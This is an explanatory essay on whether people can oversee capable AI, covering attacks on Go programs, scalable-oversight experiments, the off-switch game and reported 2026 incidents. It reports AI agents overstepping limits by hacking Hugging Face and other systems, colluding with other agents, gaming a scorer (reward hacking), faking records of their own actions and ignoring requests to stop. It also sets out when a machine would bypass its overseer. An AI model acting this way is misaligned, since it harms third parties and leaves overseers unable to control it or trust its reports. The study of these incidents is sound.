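KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attack stopped working, but the researchers trained their program further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested more thorough repairs. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist one attack and then faced a new one. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. In each case they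 trained a new attacker against the repaired program:

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

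The repairs helped, since attackers won less often against the repaired versions of KataGo even when some of those versions searched much more deeply. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers also took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. But each repair worked mainly against attacks KataGo had already met. To a human, the new rings were slight variations on the old one, and anybody who could defend against one could probably defend against them all. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

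A person who knew about the ring could therefore usefully supervise KataGo, even though she would lose every normal game against it. She would let it play and step in only when a ring began to form. But she would know to watch for one only because researchers had found the weakness with a great deal of computing power, and anyone who wanted to beat KataGo could use the same knowledge.

### Why losing at chess cost people no control

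A chess engine can only propose moves, which a person or another simple program plays on the board. Its calculations cover only chess positions, so they don't include money, other computers or the person about to switch it off. Someone who switches it off loses only a game.

A chess player doesn't need to understand an engine's reasoning, because the rules settle who won. Even the engine's developers may not understand it. The New Atlantis reports that Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, said nobody really knew how its chess program AlphaZero weighed a rook against a knight. This gap in understanding is merely interesting in chess, though it would be alarming in a medical or military system.

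These protections come from the engine being able only to propose moves, not from chess being a narrow skill. An engine could become ten times better at chess and remain harmless as long as that stayed true. MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had a much narrower task than a chess engine and was far less sophisticated, but it contributed to 346 deaths because it could move part of the aircraft's tail.

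A narrow goal is not enough to keep an AI within the game either. Suppose someone asks a general AI agent to win a game of chess and lets it use the computer running the game. The easiest way to win might be to edit the file that stores the position. The agent's only goal would be to win, but it would have acted outside the game. With more access, it might find other people's computers useful for winning too.

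### Banned in tournaments, used everywhere else

People can block a machine in one setting and rely on it in another. Organisers of ordinary chess tournaments forbid players to consult an engine during a game, but the same players use engines to prepare at home. Edwards describes databases that store other users' computer analysis and evaluate opening moves, and tables that give perfect play for any position with seven or fewer pieces. Go professionals use KataGo in much the same way.

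Engines still influence the game despite the ban. According to TechSpot, Magnus Carlsen stopped defending his world title after 2021 and turned more to faster chess, where preparation matters less. He also promotes a variant that shuffles the starting position, so that memorised engine analysis is of little use. It, too, is now called freestyle chess. Some younger grandmasters look for positions that engines underrate and human opponents find difficult.

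Correspondence chess allows engines largely because nobody can police players in their own homes. Tournament bans survive because officials can watch the players and because spectators want to see people play, even though engines would produce better games. Most customers of an insurer or a software company have no such preference for people. They want the work done well and cheaply, so a firm that kept AI out would gain little.

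The ban also preserves human skill. Players have to win games on their own, so thousands still learn to play very well, and some can tell when an engine's advice is useless to a human. Office workers who delegate to AI may lose their skills, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, unless an employer makes them do some of the work without it.

### What carries over to agents

Two findings from chess and Go probably apply to AI agents that act in the world. First, people's help can become worthless as a machine improves. This happens sooner for fast decisions than for slow ones, and those involved may argue for years about whether it has happened. Second, a machine that outperforms people on average can keep weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Tseng and colleagues expect such weaknesses to be harder to remove outside Go, which has fixed rules and a limited choice of moves each turn.

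The protections are less likely to carry over. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer can intervene effectively only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to take it. A chess player watching an engine has almost none of that understanding, but this does no harm because she has complete control and a bad move can only lose a game. An agent that can send emails, spend money and change software may do damage before anyone looks at its work. Its owner may also have no clear result, like checkmate, by which to judge whether it succeeded. If it reorganises a company's supply chain, a decision that raises profits this year might ruin the company in three years.

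Developers can restore some of the protection by restricting an agent's access, for instance by letting it draft a payment but not send it. That makes the agent more like a chess engine, which suggests moves for a person to play, but people want agents largely because they can act without waiting for a person.

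## Can a weaker overseer judge a stronger system?

A person who approves an AI agent's proposals before they take effect still has to tell the good ones from the bad. She can sometimes do this even if the agent is better at the work than she is, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly name two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute without having to trust the source.

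Much research on scalable oversight (methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system) aims to extend this advantage to harder questions. It has worked best in mathematics.

### A proof that nobody has read

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. The author states a theorem and then writes out every step, including those a textbook would skip. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, she writes the number as 2k, squares it to get 4k², and rewrites that as 2 × 2k². A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from something already proved, regardless of why anyone thought of the step.

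On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. It holds that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half. If the hypothesis is true, the primes stray as little as possible from the standard estimate of how many there are. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for a person to read.

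The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several checkers to guard against a bug in the kernel, and that two of these have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recompiled all 175,187 files. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in about 3 minutes.

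A perfect kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Someone could define "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean as something easier, prove that, and get no error message. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that definition more than a year earlier. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

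The proof is therefore about as certain as a computer check can make it, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, does not yet count it as one. Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December its president, Martin Bridson, still said "We haven’t decided", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Mathematicians were still studying a separate 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who did not use AI.

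Nobody fully understands Alpöge's proof, including Alpöge. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. He has a point about mathematics, where people want to know why a result is true and what else follows from it. The case is still encouraging for oversight, because someone who could never have found the proof can safely rely on the theorem. People may also come to understand the proof later. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut it to about 76,000 lines.

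### What happened to the other 722

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten mathematical results the company published in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts at once. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model produced them after being given about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

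OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, and it also revised 14 others. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the batch to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked.

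Finding those errors is slow, and a specialist can easily spend several days checking a result that took three hours to compute. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and thought that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

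A valid certificate can cover less than people assume. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the solution took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but no computer had checked the paper's argument, which readers may have trusted because of the certificate.

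Outsiders could not check another of OpenAI's claims, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, because the company kept its 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Why most decisions have no such checker

Lean can help only with a question that can be stated exactly. Suppose an AI recommends that a health service close a small maternity ward and move the staff to a larger hospital. A program can check the sums in the budget, but not whether the longer drive will lead to deaths, which depends on roads, weather and midwives. It also can't check whether the savings justify making some women travel further, because people disagree about that. The outcome may not show whether closing the ward was right, since nobody will see what would have happened if it had stayed open.

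Some precise questions have answers that are hard to check. A lawyer can show that a contract has a loophole by pointing to the clause, but to show that it has none, she has to rule out every reading of every clause. Developers who want to know that a system will never do something dangerous likewise have to rule out every way it could happen, and no short answer like "83 and 97" will do that for them.

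Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer's success at catching errors depends partly on whether the errors are detectable. Errors in a formal proof are detectable, but it is doubtful whether those in the maternity ward are.

It is also unclear how far success at mathematics carries over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that AI might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One reason is that developers can train a system intensively on problems a program can mark. If that is right, AI will improve fastest where its work is easiest to check. That would make oversight easier, but developers also sell their systems for work that no program can mark, where the overseer has to rely on her own judgement or on help from other AI.

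### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Companies already train language models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers. People had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After the training, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems.

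In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn to do better than the judge who trained it. They used a small model in place of the human judge, trained it on a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

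(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 75% with the weak model's labels and 90% with correct labels, the share is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%. The share is zero if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 100% if the teacher's mistakes don't lower the strong model's score.

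When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they disagreed with the labels. Ordinary training on the weaker model's labels recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their products.

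GPT-4 could outdo its teacher because it had already learned a lot about language, so the labels mainly had to show which task the researchers wanted done. This works reasonably well if the teacher's mistakes are random, because the right answers then follow a more consistent pattern that the model can learn, but it works badly if the teacher always makes the same mistake. For example, a grader who consistently mistakes confidence for accuracy will teach a capable model to sound confident.

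The experiment is now nearly three years old, and its models are far behind current ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares human researchers with AI agents on the same problem. Two people spent a week trying known methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then worked on it for five days and recovered 97%. But the agents' method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some agents also tried to game the score. The researchers could catch this and calculate the 97% because they had the correct answers, which overseers of a system that knows more than anyone else won't have.

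### Letting two strong models argue

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone points it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. If one system defends a recommendation with a 1,000-step argument, the other has to find only one bad step, and the judge can then check that step instead of all 1,000. The proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

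Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about stories that the debating models could read and the judges could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers and could quote passages that a program checked against the story.

| Judge | Correct without a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
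| Person | 60% | 88% |

Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is reassuring because one fear about debate is that the better talker will win regardless of the truth.

But these judges could have understood the story if they had been given it. The program that verified quotations also gave them a few facts that neither side could fake, a small version of what Lean gives mathematicians. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen. Overseeing a more intelligent system is closer to the case where everyone has the same information and the debaters are simply more capable, as in mathematics and logic questions. In that case, debate had mixed results compared with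 letting the judge answer alone.

Debate can also fail when a long argument is wrong but even an honest opponent cannot find the error.

### How quickly oversight fails as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treated oversight as a contest between two language models, in which one tried to get something past the other, the overseer. They tested many pairs of models, rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, and fitted curves to estimate how often the overseer would win at a given gap in ability.

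They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on up to the system people want to supervise. Each smaller step is safer, but every step has to work. If a chain has four steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

With a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

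| Task | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about spotting the hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below her opponent would score about 9%, and the overseer did little better in three of the four tasks. In Debate the overseer succeeded about half the time, but so would a judge who chose between two answers at random. The success rates fall further as the gap in ratings widens.

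These figures apply to a system that is trying to beat its overseer. A system that makes unintentional mistakes, or that helps its overseer understand it, should be easier to supervise. If an overseer has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, she has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. That may be good enough for petty fraud, where the first few losses are small. But she also has a 90% chance of missing the first attempt, which matters more if one success does permanent damage.

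Another problem with nested oversight is that the models may not be independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that a language model acting as judge favours models that make mistakes similar to its own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A long chain of AI overseers could therefore offer much less protection than its length suggests, because the later overseers may miss the same errors as the first.

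A weaker overseer can also inspect the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitoring its model's written reasoning had become less reliable.

### Would a machine let itself be switched off?

An overseer who cannot judge every action might still be safe if the system deferred to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a system would do so. In the paper's model, a machine's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person never makes mistakes, letting her decide is at least as good as the alternatives, because she will stop harmful actions and allow useful ones.

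Suppose the machine is 95% sure that an action is worth +10 to the person and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

If it defers to a perfect overseer, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

So the machine gains 1 by keeping its off switch in her hands. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

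0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.05 × e × (−20) = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 9.5%. An overseer who is wrong one time in ten is already slightly too unreliable. The limit gets much stricter as the machine becomes surer of itself:

| How sure the machine is that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | It defers if the overseer errs less than |
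|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Progress in AI shifts both sides of this comparison against the overseer. A more capable machine will usually have better grounds to be confident. Its overseer will probably make more mistakes, because the decisions are harder to follow and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, she gets less practice.

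The kind of mistake an overseer makes also matters. If she approves everything, deferring to her is worth 8.5, the same as acting alone, so the machine has no reason to resist her, but she gives no protection. A cautious overseer might stop every bad action but also block 15% of the good ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.85 × 9.5, or about 8.1, so by its own estimate the machine would do better to bypass her. Smooth cooperation between a machine and its supervisor is therefore weak evidence that the supervision works.

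If the machine's estimates are accurate, people are also better off when it refuses to defer. They get 8.5 on average by leaving it alone, and less if an unreliable overseer interferes. TCAS is an example, since pilots are safer obeying it. But people can lose out when the machine is overconfident. Suppose it estimates that 95% of such actions are good when only 80% are, and the overseer errs 15% of the time. The machine acts on its own, because 15% is above its limit of 9.5%. Acting is then actually worth 4, while deferring would have been worth 8 − 12 × 0.15 = 6.2. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey made the related objection that a machine whose designers gave it the wrong starting beliefs may ignore an instruction to shut down, even if it is uncertain about what humans want.

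This assumes that the machine's goals match the person's. A machine with other goals would have no such reason to defer, however uncertain it was. In either case, developers would be unwise to let the machine decide whether it can be switched off. They can put the switch out of its reach and limit what it can do before someone switches it off, but they then have to make sure those limits hold.

### Is full control impossible, and is it necessary?

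After the Riemann announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, according to OhmyNews (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already concluded in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that full control is impossible and that partial control is probably not enough.

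Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to one. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger wherever it judges best, such as the gym, without waiting for an order. The more the car uses its own judgement, the less control the passenger has, but if it uses none, the passenger may die on the motorway. Yampolskiy also points out a paradox in literal obedience, which is that a machine cannot obey the order "Disobey!"

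The paradox proves very little, because no employee can obey that order either, and employers still direct their employees' work. The car example is more serious, because it shows that a person gives up some control whenever she lets a machine interpret her wishes. But a passenger whose car heads for a toilet can say that she meant the hospital. As long as she can correct the car in this way and it then goes where she meant, she has as much control as she needs, though not full control in Yampolskiy's sense.

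In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Yampolskiy's, but more mathematically. They argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This follows from Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Mathematics has the same kind of limit. Unverifiable World's *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement in a sufficiently rich system has a proof, although a computer can always check a proof it is given. That limit didn't stop anyone from checking Alpöge's proof. Similarly, developers don't have to judge every possible program, because they could run only those they can verify. In practice, they don't know how to verify much about today's AI models, which is a serious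 problem but doesn't prove that verification is impossible.

Yampolskiy's remaining argument is that when a failure could mean extinction, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Small risks do add up. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to nearly 10% over a century, while a yearly chance of one in ten million comes to about 0.001%. Neither risk is compatible with full control, but a sensible government would forbid the first and might well accept the second. Whether control is adequate depends on the size of the risk, and an argument that the risk can't be zero does not show how large it is.

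Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a compatible view by comparing AI's capability with people's combined capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt it. Safeguards may still have enough margin even if AI capability grows faster, while a gap that is stable may already be too wide. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the useful questions are what a particular system is allowed to do, how bad the consequences could be, and whether anyone could intervene in time.

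Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover easier cases. But failure in the worst case is little evidence about easier ones, and he concedes that people can fully control something as simple as a noughts-and-crosses program. He is right that nobody has shown how to control the system he describes, and the experiments with weak overseers give no reason to think that anyone is close. Until somebody shows how, adequate control probably requires developers not to build that system, or at least not to give it the means to act without them.

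## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how people responded

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents at OpenAI gained ways to act that the company had tried to block. Without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and later into some of OpenAI's own systems. How companies, governments and employees reacted is the most direct test so far of the rival predictions about how people treat capable machines.

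### An exam that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit the weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses on its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other.

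OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended, but the agents rarely gave up. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. Of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

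Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had managed to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group. The agents also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

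Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to avoid being caught cheating, though people often say they were trying to steal the answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag at the start and passed.

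As far as anyone can tell from the agents' written reasoning, they were trying to get a high score, not to gain power or take revenge. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as its designer intended. In an older example, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same bonus targets and never finished the race. OpenAI thinks its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools during training, and the training had then reinforced this.

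Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. Another hesitated for the same reason, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. At least one declined to take part and called the activity malicious, according to an extract in the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

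Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, all small in scale. In the cases they saw, the agents always said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a person, but a person relying on the same record could be misled just as easily.

### Eight weeks from noticing to understanding

The technical report by OpenAI allows a fairly exact reconstruction of who knew what:

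| Date in 2026 | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the agents' message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
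| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alarm goes off at OpenAI about activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alarm with the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents had left their first note for each other on 12 May, so someone noticed within about two weeks. The company took roughly eight more weeks to grasp how serious the problem was. Thomas Cao had proposed judging oversight by both delays, and at OpenAI the second was much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June the staff had good evidence and an off switch, but decided they didn't need to use it. The leaders who handled the crash a week later did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

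Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The alarm on 19 July was about a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not broken into those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out what they had done elsewhere.

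Within hours of understanding what had happened, the company stopped the active tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and the agents did not prevent this. Hindustan Times reports that in September the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI had failed to direct or constrain its agents. It could stop them, but it didn't learn of their attack on Hugging Face until nine days after it began. People who can stop a system only after it has done damage can hardly stop it reliably, so the incident fits the definition fairly well, even though people regained control and the harm was limited.

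The independent inquiry had far less freedom than an air accident investigation. OpenAI limited the period it covered, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes this restriction. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards or ask whether the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they marked any important removal. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. One reader on LessWrong demanded that investigators of AI incidents get the same access and editorial independence as American transport investigators, by law if necessary. METR itself wants companies to log such incidents and open the worst ones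 to deeper, ideally independent, investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The investigators also had too much to read, about 1,300 extremely long records, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They had little choice, and according to the theory of gradual delegation, this is how people will usually come to rely on AI.

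### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, someone had mistakenly connected a cybersecurity test to the internet, so the models did not need to escape, but that mistake does not explain everything they did online. One model attacked a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's and deleted some of the business's records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and the fourth read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort.

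METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, including Google and Meta. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. This is weak evidence of a worsening trend, because the count includes only what people report, and the news from Hugging Face probably made people more alert to incidents.

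On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. This time nobody outside the company had found the problem first. OpenAI, quoted in Hindustan Times, guesses that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but says it is uncertain. If the guess is right, a safety measure caused the problem.

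### Short pauses and new releases

Companies held capable AI back. OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the models it was preparing for release. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got onto the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI paused more training and said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards.

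OpenAI also withheld a finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that developers will always release a system once it is ready, since OpenAI could have sold the model and it had not harmed any customer.

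But no regulator ordered any of this, and the pauses were short. By comparison, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and security in the meantime, as a pause is meant to allow, but an agent still got out of an isolated environment less than three weeks after Astra's release began.

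Pausing training is also cheaper than it sounds, at least at first, because a company can keep selling its existing models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August. Anthropic's went from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. A pause becomes expensive once a rival's newer model starts taking customers. Anthropic had allowed for this in February, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It still paused some training that summer, so the weaker promise did not rule out restraint.

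In late September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes as a promise to "self-police". The same article mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence.

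Some businesses that use AI have been more cautious. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can access and working out how to stop them if they exceed their authority. In June, before the attack, India's central bank proposed that the firms it regulates must be able to override or suspend a model, with a kill switch if necessary. A bank has good reason to take such precautions even if its competitors don't, because it would lose its own money if an agent misbehaved.

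### What happened to the people who objected

In Bostrom's story, a good safety record makes the doubters look foolish. By September 2026, AI's safety record was no longer good, and the doubters included people who ran AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Companies also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter by employees of AI companies.

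Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and warned that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research there, replied publicly that Coxon was right, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Unlike the Post Office, which had told subpostmasters that nobody else had their problem, Hubinger acknowledged the problem, but Anthropic continued to train models.

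The objectors had some effect. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to do the same. The evaluators should make problems easier to find, but they do not limit how fast either company moves. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and called for common limits that companies would pass only once they understood how their models behaved. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reports that Altman called Pachocki's essay OpenAI's most important publication in some time. Such an agreement would change the outcome, but only if competitors joined and someone could check that they complied.

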